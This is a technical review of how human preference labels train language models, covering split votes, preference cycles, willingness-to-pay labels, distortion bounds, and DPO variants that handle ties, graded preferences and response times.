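Shirali and colleagues propose remedies that need different amounts of information about annotators. If the dataset links pairs of labels from the same person, a developer can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and correct the DPO loss for that variation. In a small simulation, DPO favored compromise responses, while the corrected version favored those with the highest average reward.

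If every type of user labels every pair, a developer can train on the unanimous votes and discard the others. Suppose a panel contains three experienced users who prefer A by 2 and two beginners who prefer B by 6. The log-odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are the sum of the five gaps, $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 6 = -6$. Dividing by five gives the correct average gap, 1.2 in B's favor. But the panel would be unanimous only about once in 600 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, no loss that trains the policy directly on the panel's votes can use the non-unanimous ones and still guarantee finding the best policy.

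The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama 3 8B with three artificial user types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Compared with training on anonymous labels, the method raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for DPO. They redrew the votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so these figures don't account for the discarded votes. A more practical option is to train a reward model for each user type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label, but the developer has to know each annotator's type.

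### Preference cycles

A group of annotators can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if every member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that matched these majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry fit instead gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, where the real vote is two to one.

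*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward model can match every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the log-odds around any loop of comparisons to add up to zero. In the example, each of the three steps contributes $\log 2$, so they add up to 2.08. Uneven attention can break this rule even without a cycle, as it did when B overtook A.

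Xing tested whether a single score for each model could explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds did not fit any such set of scores. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent, and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred. However, the misfit was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes came from many people and prompts, so the cause could be differences in values, uneven attention or both.

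AI judges can also produce preference cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's choices may look incoherent because the model switches between several consistent rankings. The paper gives a method for recovering those rankings from the combined choices.

Another approach is to score pairs of responses instead of single responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the general preference model, which represents each response as a list of numbers and computes a score that changes sign when the two responses are swapped. In a simple version, a response with numbers $(u_1, u_2)$ scores $u_1v_2 - u_2v_1$ against one with numbers $(v_1, v_2)$. Three responses whose numbers are points spaced evenly on a circle around the origin then beat one another in a cycle. This model can represent a cycle accurately, but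 no response beats all the others, so developers still have to decide what objective to train the policy on.

### Questions that change the answer

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover tested whether ratings and direct comparisons lead to the same preferences. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the two responses in each pair and could mark them "equal". The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and converted the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4.

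The two formats gave different results for 59.4 percent of the pairs when humans annotated them, and for 58 percent when GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on 42,000 pairs. Most of this disagreement involved a tie. For the human annotators, one format gave a tie and the other a winner in 45 percent of pairs, and the two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2 percent. Among pairs where both formats gave a winner, about a third had opposite winners.

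The human results mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement, because different people did the two tasks. Even when all annotators compared responses, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when one side chose "equal." Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate the two responses side by side, and the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate ratings in 58 percent of pairs. This suggests that seeing both responses together may matter as much as the choice between rating and comparing. To isolate the effect of the format, the same people would have to do both tasks and repeat each one.

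The format used for evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the model trained on comparisons gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5.0. Collecting more labels in either format would have made that format's result more precise, but it would not have shown which format better reflects what users want.

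Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change an annotator's score. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7 percent of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

### Choosing a remedy

Each cause calls for a different test and a different next step:

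| Cause of the split vote | How to test for it | What to collect next |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Ask the same people again a few days later | More labels |
| Missed facts | Point out the relevant fact and ask again | Answers to a question about that fact, or a more careful judge's verdict |
| Different values | Check whether individuals repeat their own answers while disagreeing with one another | Annotator identity, with repeated labels or ratings of strength |
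| Format or wording | Ask the same people in two ways | Answers to a different question, closer to the decision users face |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers who can't afford to run these tests on a whole dataset repeat a small part of it. But repetition doesn't show whether annotators understood the question the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently and look as if they have different values. Neither more labels nor a separate reward model for each person will resolve the disagreement. The developer has to ask what the annotators thought the question meant, then rewrite it.

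## What no number of comparisons can reveal

Even if annotators never made mistakes, never disagreed, and compared every pair of responses to every prompt, their choices could still fail to show which of two language models is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method based only on such comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. The comparisons rank the responses to each prompt, but they don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another.

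### Two models and two prompts

Imagine two models whose responses differ on only two prompts. When asked for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, model A gives the right dose and model B gives a dangerous one. When asked for a thank-you note, B writes a warmer one than A. Annotators prefer A's response to the first prompt and B's to the second, so each model has one win.

Two developers could agree with both labels and still want different models. The first values the correct dose at 100 and the warmer note at 1, so prefers model A. The second is building a greeting-card app, values the dose at 1 and the note at 5, and prefers model B. Their preference data are identical, so a training algorithm gives both the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers also rank all the other responses to each prompt in the same order.

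Counting wins can favor the worse model. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model wins two of three prompts with improvements worth 0.2 each, while the other wins the third by correcting a medical error, an improvement worth 100.

The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it holds even when all annotators want the same thing. It assumes that the developer can rank any two models, that the rankings are transitive, that they don't jump when a model's response probabilities change slightly, and that mixing both models with the same third model doesn't change which one the developer prefers. Under these assumptions, the value of a policy is a sum over prompts and responses:

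$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Multiplying every reward for one prompt by 100 leaves every comparison unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking of models. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't give the developer the common scale they need to measure differences across prompts.

The theorem matters only when training forces a trade-off. If some achievable model gave both the right dose and the warmer note, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these may have had doubtful labels.

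Comparisons between whole models would avoid the problem, because the developer could say which model is better overall. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models, which is too slow for collecting thousands of labels.

### Choice frequencies and importance

The theorem assumes that each label always identifies the better response. If judges instead chose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, multiplying the rewards for one prompt by 100 would change how often they chose each response, and enough repeated comparisons would reveal the scale of the rewards.

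Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people prefer one response to another can be a poor guide to how important the difference is. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give these two improvements about the same reward gap. These frequencies are also hard to measure, since most datasets have one label per pair and measuring a large gap takes thousands of labels for that pair.

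### Adding willingness to pay to DPO

To measure the strength of preference that comparisons leave out, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Their dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Labelers reported that naming an amount made each judgment take 6 to 10 percent longer. The researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation so that someone who named large sums for everything would not dominate the data.

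Their training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), uses these amounts as targets for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = (m - w)^2$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin between the two responses and $w$ is the adjusted willingness to pay. The loss has the same form as IPO's, but IPO sets the target to one half for every pair. The researchers prove that a reward model trained on these amounts leads to the best achievable model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses and a dollar is worth the same everywhere. In practice, the labelers only stated what they would pay and did not have to pay it.

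The first of three experiments tested the theorem's claim most directly. Labelers judged responses to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. CDPO favored the model they chose in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3 percent. The methods favored different models in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with a tie counting as right for both. Payment amounts therefore helped when the methods disagreed, but choices alone were enough in most cases.

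In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labelers. CDPO received the exact difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, while DPO received only which response scored higher. A Mistral-7B model trained with CDPO had a 50 percent higher average reward than one trained with DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than the DPO model after 14,000. These gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the strength labels contained no human noise and the same reward model scored the results.

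The third experiment trained the same model on the real payment data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the response that people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
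| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as the theory predicts. But most of these rates are close to chance, and both models lost nearly every comparison on Arena-Hard. There is still little evidence that real payment data improve a full-sized training run.

### How much average utility a method can lose

A similar gap in the data appears when many users judge a single prompt. Shirali and colleagues showed that anonymous votes can't determine which response has the higher average reward, as when 60 percent of people mildly prefer one answer and 40 percent strongly prefer the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a training method can lose as a result. They define its distortion as

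$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of the utility it could have had. Each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. A user chooses between responses with utilities $u$ and $u'$ according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward gap of $\eta(u-u')$, so $\eta$ is the largest reward gap any user can have.

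For example, suppose $\eta$ is 5 and 10 percent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B. The other 90 percent get 0.044 from B and 0 from A. The first group almost always votes for A, and the second group votes for B about 55 percent of the time, so the total vote is an even split. Yet the average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.04 for B. Swapping the names of the two responses would give the same even split, so a method that uses only the votes can't determine which response has 2.5 times the average utility.

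With two responses, a method could at least choose at random and be right half the time. If the valuable response is one of many, all tied with one another, a random choice will almost never find it. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is 1.3 when $\eta$ is 2, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5.0 when it is 10. The bounds for particular methods, with unlimited comparisons and large $\eta$, are as follows:

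| Method | Policy free to move away from the reference | Limit on how far the policy can move |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\eta$, and at most a constant times $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without any bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $\eta/2$ | At least about $\eta/2$ |

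Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. It does this without giving each response a score. If one response beats every other, the policy always gives that response. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal majorities, it gives each response a third of the time. In practice, developers approximate such a policy by training a model against its earlier versions.

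The guarantee for Nash learning follows from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For a user with utility $a$ for the policy's response and $b$ for a rival response,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(a-b)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\,a - c\,b, \qquad c = \sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12$$

The left side is the user's chance of choosing the policy's response, minus one half. Its average over users and responses can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The average of $b$ is therefore at most $\eta/(4c)$ times the average of $a$. That ratio equals the lower bound for all methods, so no method can guarantee a better ratio from one comparison per user. The argument still works when the policy has to stay near the reference, because the best policy within that limit is one of the policies the Nash policy has to match.

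Distortion is a ratio calculated for the worst-case population, and it can make a small loss look large. In the example with A and B, choosing the wrong response loses 60 percent of the achievable utility, but only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set, which comparisons can't determine.

### Why RLHF may do better than the first bounds suggest

The exponential bound suggested that RLHF could fail badly for users with different preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, traces that result to a mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the compared responses. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

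Oko and colleagues study RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the learned rewards. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under one source to that under the other. Over a range of penalty strengths they call representative, the distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two sources are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

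The reply therefore removes the main theoretical reason to expect Nash learning to do far better, provided that developers compare responses from the reference policy. This is another reason to collect fresh pairs in each round. The mismatch with the reference policy can be large when another model wrote the responses. If each token of a 200-token response is 5 percent more likely under one model than the other, $B$ is about 10.

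The reply does not remove the minimum loss of about $\eta/2$. The conference's summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes RLHF with matching sources as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model," but the bound does not guarantee this when $\eta$ is large.

A developer may want to avoid responses that many people hate instead of maximizing average utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one. They cite results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences under some assumptions about how those preferences are structured, and that asking people to pick the best of three responses can also work.

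### What ratings add and what they cost

These theorems quantify the information that comparisons leave out, but not the noise that stronger questions add. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both in a study of Chinese paintings. They had 15 experts judge 150 paintings on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. Each expert rated the 50 paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of the same paintings.

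The experts agreed more when they compared than when they rated. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the researchers report that the gap remained when they used equal numbers of judgments.

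The experts only compared paintings within a category, so the comparisons ranked landscapes and figure paintings separately but couldn't show whether a good landscape was better than a good figure painting. Ratings provided a common 1-to-5 scale, and Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on it. They then turned the comparisons into scores with two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them.

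The categories play the same role here as prompts do in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, so the study suggests a cheap compromise that uses comparisons to order answers within each prompt and a smaller number of reliable ratings to set the scale across prompts. A shared scale may not be evenly spaced, though. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1, which is why they asked about money. Experts with shared training in painting may also use a scale more consistently than crowdworkers judging answers on every subject.

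### When a binary choice is enough

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey posted as a preprint in August, concludes that binary preferences carry most of the information needed to recover a general preference. It analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators judge each pair of responses, score the strength of their preference, and explain it in writing. A simple classifier learned to predict the majority's choice from one annotator's choice. Adding that annotator's score, and then the written explanation, which a small language model had converted into 384 numbers, improved the predictions only modestly.

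This design favors the binary choice because the target is a majority of binary choices that includes the annotator's own vote. If three annotators all voted at random, each would still match the majority 75 percent of the time. The target also leaves out preference strength, so a score can help only to the extent that people agree more on strong preferences than on weak ones. A simple classifier working from a compressed version of the text probably misses much of an explanation's content.

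When the researchers changed the target to the strength of the preference, the explanations became very informative. They reduced the uncertainty about strength by 0.89 bits beyond what could be inferred from the choice alone, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the explanations among annotators. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The researchers conclude that the value of each kind of feedback depends on the goal. Their result is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, because predicting which response most people prefer doesn't require trade-offs between prompts.

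### Preferred answers and safer answers

In medicine, a general preference may not be enough. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

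The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative harmlessness score in 18.0 percent of its ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered different mixes of questions, so these figures don't establish which is safer.

Comparisons by the same clinician on the same question are better evidence. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 of them:

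| Criterion | Preferred answer scored lower | Scores equal | Preferred answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less safe. Far more often, they gave both answers the same safety score and chose for some other reason, which is sensible. But the dataset records a choice between a safe and a dangerous answer in the same way as a choice between two equally safe ones.

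Elhassan and colleagues also tested which qualities best predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy together. The researchers call the first group surface features, but completeness can affect safety, as when an answer leaves out a warning sign.

The researchers reversed any choice in which the rejected answer had scored higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model so that the ranking of models would reflect safety. This changed the order of the models and corrected the few labels that contradicted the clinicians' own scores. But each reversed label still counts as one win, whether the originally preferred answer was slightly inaccurate or recommended a dangerous dose.

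## Asking for ties, strength of preference and rankings

Developers can learn more from a comparison by making small changes to the question, such as letting annotators call a tie, asking how strong their preference is, or asking them to rank several responses at once. The answers are only useful if the developer also has a realistic model of how people give them.

### Letting annotators call a tie

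The Bradley-Terry model always produces a winner. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it by supposing that judges can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$ and call such pairs a tie. If response A is better than response B by a reward gap of $\Delta$, then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),$$

and a tie has the remaining probability. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

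$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the models then predict:

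| Outcome | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response wins | 73.1% | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | Not possible | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Worse response wins | 26.9% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

At a gap of 1, the better response wins 2.7 times as often as the worse one in both Davidson's model and the Bradley-Terry model. In the Rao-Kupper model it wins 4.4 times as often, because ties replace a larger share of the mistaken choices than of the correct ones. The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models differ most on wide gaps. At a gap of 5, the chance of a tie is 2 percent under Rao-Kupper and 14 percent under Davidson.

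To use either model in DPO, the researchers replace $\Delta$ with the policy's margin and minimize $-\log P(\text{tie})$ on tied pairs. Each step on a tied pair then moves the margin toward zero. At a margin of 2, the step's coefficient is $0.67\beta$ with the Rao-Kupper model and $0.23\beta$ with Davidson's.

In the translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse. The two versions of DPO that model ties performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference policy.

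The tie models also made the policy less certain about ties it had not seen. On held-out Chinese-English pairs, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs margins with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often strongly favored one of two equally good translations. The Rao-Kupper version reduced this to 1.3. It correctly identified more ties than DPO (71.7 percent, compared with 33.1) but fewer clear pairs (74.5 percent, compared with 87.1). The 2025 conference version of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that the new variants outperformed DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

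All these ties came from automatic scores, so the experiments don't measure how people would use a tie button or how long they would take. If annotators call a tie because they missed the wrong notice period in the contract example, the tie loss teaches the policy that the wrong answer is as good as the right one. Discarding the pair would at least avoid that. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would let a developer train only on the ties marked "equally good".

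### Grading the preference

Annotators can often say more than who won, for example that a response is "slightly better" or "much better." A developer can turn each grade into a number $z$, the chance that the annotator would pick response A if forced to choose, and train with the loss

$$-z\log\sigma(m) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the policy's margin in favor of A. The step is proportional to $z - \sigma(m)$. With a forced choice, $z$ can only be 0 or 1.

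Grades reduce noise because a forced choice between close responses adds a coin flip to the annotator's judgment. Suppose an annotator who finds A slightly better would pick it 75 percent of the time. The forced choice records a 0 or a 1, while the grade records 0.75. The average step is the same, but it varies less from label to label. Let $p$ be the average of $z$. Since $z$ lies between 0 and 1, $z^2$ is never larger than $z$, and therefore

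$$\text{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}[z^2] - p^2 \;\le\; p - p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which is the variance of a forced choice.

The reduction can be large. If 60 percent of annotators say A is slightly better, 20 percent call a tie and 20 percent say B is slightly better, the average of $z$ is 0.6. Forced choices with the same average would have a variance of 0.24, but the grades have a variance of 0.04, so one graded label estimates the average as precisely as six forced choices. Grades also limit saturation. If everyone says A is slightly better, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10, whereas with unanimous forced choices the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

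These benefits depend on assigning each grade the right margin. If annotators who say "slightly better" would pick that response only 60 percent of the time, the margin should be 0.41, and collecting more grades will not correct a wrong margin. A developer can check the margins by having annotators grade a sample of pairs and then make forced choices on the same pairs some days later.

Grading the strength of a preference should take little extra time. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers were only slightly slower when they had to name a sum of money, and choosing among a few grades is probably easier.

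### Tie training

Developers can also use ties to make a policy rely less on irrelevant features. If annotators' preferred responses happen to be longer as well as more accurate, DPO may learn to favor length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that more data from the same source will not fix this. It proposes adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant features, with the "winner" of each pair chosen at random.

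Their argument describes each response by a list of features and assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of them, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO then amounts to a logistic regression on the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses. When margins are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the best change $\theta$ in the weights satisfies

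$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of those differences. Length can gain weight because preferred responses are longer on average, or because length is correlated with accuracy and is assigned some of accuracy's weight. More comparisons of the same kind make the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise but do not change their true values.

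The effect of ties is easiest to see when length is uncorrelated with the features that matter. Suppose a share $s$ of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties. The weight on length is then

$$\theta_{\text{length}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{s\,\mu_{\text{length}}}{s\,v + (1-s)\,t},$$

where $v$ and $t$ are the average squared differences in length in ordinary pairs and in ties. If half the pairs are ties and $t$ equals $v$, the weight falls by half. The weight on accuracy stays the same, because tied responses don't differ in accuracy and the factor $s$ cancels. Random labels produce this effect because any preference for length predicts half of the ties wrongly.

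Moya and colleagues' theorem extends this to many features. It requires small margins, bounded features and weights, balanced labels, and test data that don't differ too much from the training data. The tied responses must match on every feature that matters. The proof also needs a regularity condition, which a forum post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, calls a stability assumption. Under these conditions, ties never increase the policy's overall reliance on irrelevant features, and they reduce it if the tied responses differ in the directions the policy relies on. With a single irrelevant feature, ties also limit the harm when that feature's correlation with quality changes, but with several, the theorem only bounds the worst-case harm.

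The researchers tested the method on a language model that chose between hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were correlated with quality in the training data.

| Relation between irrelevant features and quality in the test | Accuracy of ordinary DPO | Accuracy with tie training |
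|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

This is strong evidence that the mechanism works in a language model, but the experiment made ties easy to construct. The researchers knew exactly how good each hotel was and which features were irrelevant, and they chose ties whose irrelevant features differed most. They describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem, and suggest rewriting responses to change their length, style or formatting while keeping the content.

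Ties helped ordinary DPO here but hurt it in the translation experiments, probably because of how the researchers built the ties. Two translations with nearly equal scores can still differ in important ways. For example, one can be more accurate and the other more fluent, and training on such a pair can weaken the policy's preference for both qualities. The labels also weren't random, because the translation with the slightly higher score always counted as the winner. Adding these ties reduced the average margin on held-out clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4.

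Some ties are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate that if a tie appears with each response as the winner equally often, the average step narrows its margin with strength

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{|m|}{2}\right)$$

The weight on a tie's gradient is zero if the policy already scores the two responses equally, $0.05\beta$ at a margin of 0.2 and $0.38\beta$ at a margin of 2. The method therefore trains on ordinary comparisons first, then selects the ties with the largest margins, a selection that requires no gradient calculations. Across simple models and large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties. Entropy sampling instead selects pairs that the model scores as close.

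*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the random labels with reversed ones. If preferred responses usually have a certain style, pairs that differ only in style are always labeled to favor the other style. The method weights these pairs so that the average style difference over the whole dataset is zero at the start of training. Randomly labeled ties only dilute that average. Reversed labels may therefore work faster, but the paper did not compare the two.

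Constructing ties by rewriting responses takes no annotator time, but tie training can only be as good as the judgment of what counts as a tie. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter raises the case of a developer who has only a careful judge's opinion of how good each response looks. The person who replied agrees that tie training can't improve on that judge's opinion, but says it will reduce reliance on features that impress only a hasty judge.

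### Comparing the strength of preferences

Grades such as "slightly better" have the same weakness as ratings, since two people may grade the same difference differently. A developer can avoid this by asking annotators which of two preferences they hold more strongly.

Suppose response B is better than A and worse than C. If the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, B lies in the upper half of the range between A and C. Comparing more gaps, using other responses, narrows B's position further. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that under reasonable assumptions, enough of these comparisons determine all the rewards except for the choice of zero and unit.

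In one version, a distinguishability query, an annotator sees two pairs, chooses the one that is easier to judge, and picks the winner of that pair only. The developer learns which response won and that its pair probably has the larger gap. If the Bradley-Terry formula is applied to the sizes of the gaps, an annotator would find a pair with a gap of 2 easier to judge than one with a gap of 0.5 about 82 percent of the time.

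But an easy choice isn't always an important one, so distinguishability queries can result in a large gap for a trivial improvement, such as fixing a spelling mistake (Whitfill and Slocum's example).

Asking for a preference over preferences addresses this more directly. The annotator judges both pairs and then says which preference is stronger. If the first is stronger, the developer can add this term to the DPO losses of the two pairs:

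$$-\log\sigma(m_1 - m_2)$$

The term penalizes the policy when the first margin, $m_1$, isn't larger than the second, $m_2$. If $m_1$ is 0.5 and $m_2$ is 2, its coefficient is 0.82, so training widens the first margin and narrows the second.

This question would distinguish a developer who cares most about the correct painkiller dose from one who cares most about the thank-you note, even though both make the same choices on each prompt. It would take further comparisons, with other pairs of intermediate importance, to distinguish a developer who values the correct dose 100 times as much as the warmer note from one who values it twice as much.

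### Inferring strength from response times

Kaufmann and colleagues' method tries to learn the strength of preferences without asking annotators anything extra. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are always faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore only compares response times within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator:

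1. It sorts the comparisons in a group from the fastest answer to the slowest.
2. It adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the end of the list.
3. It trains the reward model to make this order probable, using the predicted margin of each comparison as its score.

The third step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next item from those that remain. An item's chance of being next is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Suppose the predicted margins of three comparisons are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, and the annotator answered them in that order, from fastest to slowest. The probability of the ranking is

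$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7}+e^{1.0}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1} \approx 0.16$$

If the response times were in the opposite order, the probability would be 0.04. The artificial item encourages the model to give every preferred response a positive margin. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so a dataset can include comparisons without a recorded time.

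In tests with artificial preferences and simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley-Terry training on the full dataset. A control with shuffled times did not show this benefit, so it came from the information in the response times. However, the simulations were based on the assumption that stronger preferences produce faster answers, which is less certain when people read long responses and may miss a difference.

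The researchers also report better sample efficiency with language models, using agreement between annotators to estimate preference strength. Measuring agreement requires extra labels unless the developer already collects several per pair.

| Method | Extra work for the annotator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which comparison is easier | Reads two pairs but picks the winner of only one | Ease can differ from importance |
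| Asking which preference is stronger | Answers one extra question for every two comparisons | Reveals which preference is stronger but not by how much |
| Recording response times | None | Fast answers can have other causes |

### Ranking several responses

Annotators can also rank several responses to the same prompt. Picking the best two of five, in order, shows which response is preferred in seven of the ten possible pairs. Developers usually split such rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

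Splitting a choice of the best response into pairs can exaggerate the evidence. If five responses are equally good, a judge has a one-in-five chance of picking any particular one as the best. The same choice would have a probability of one in 16 if it were counted as four independent pairwise wins.

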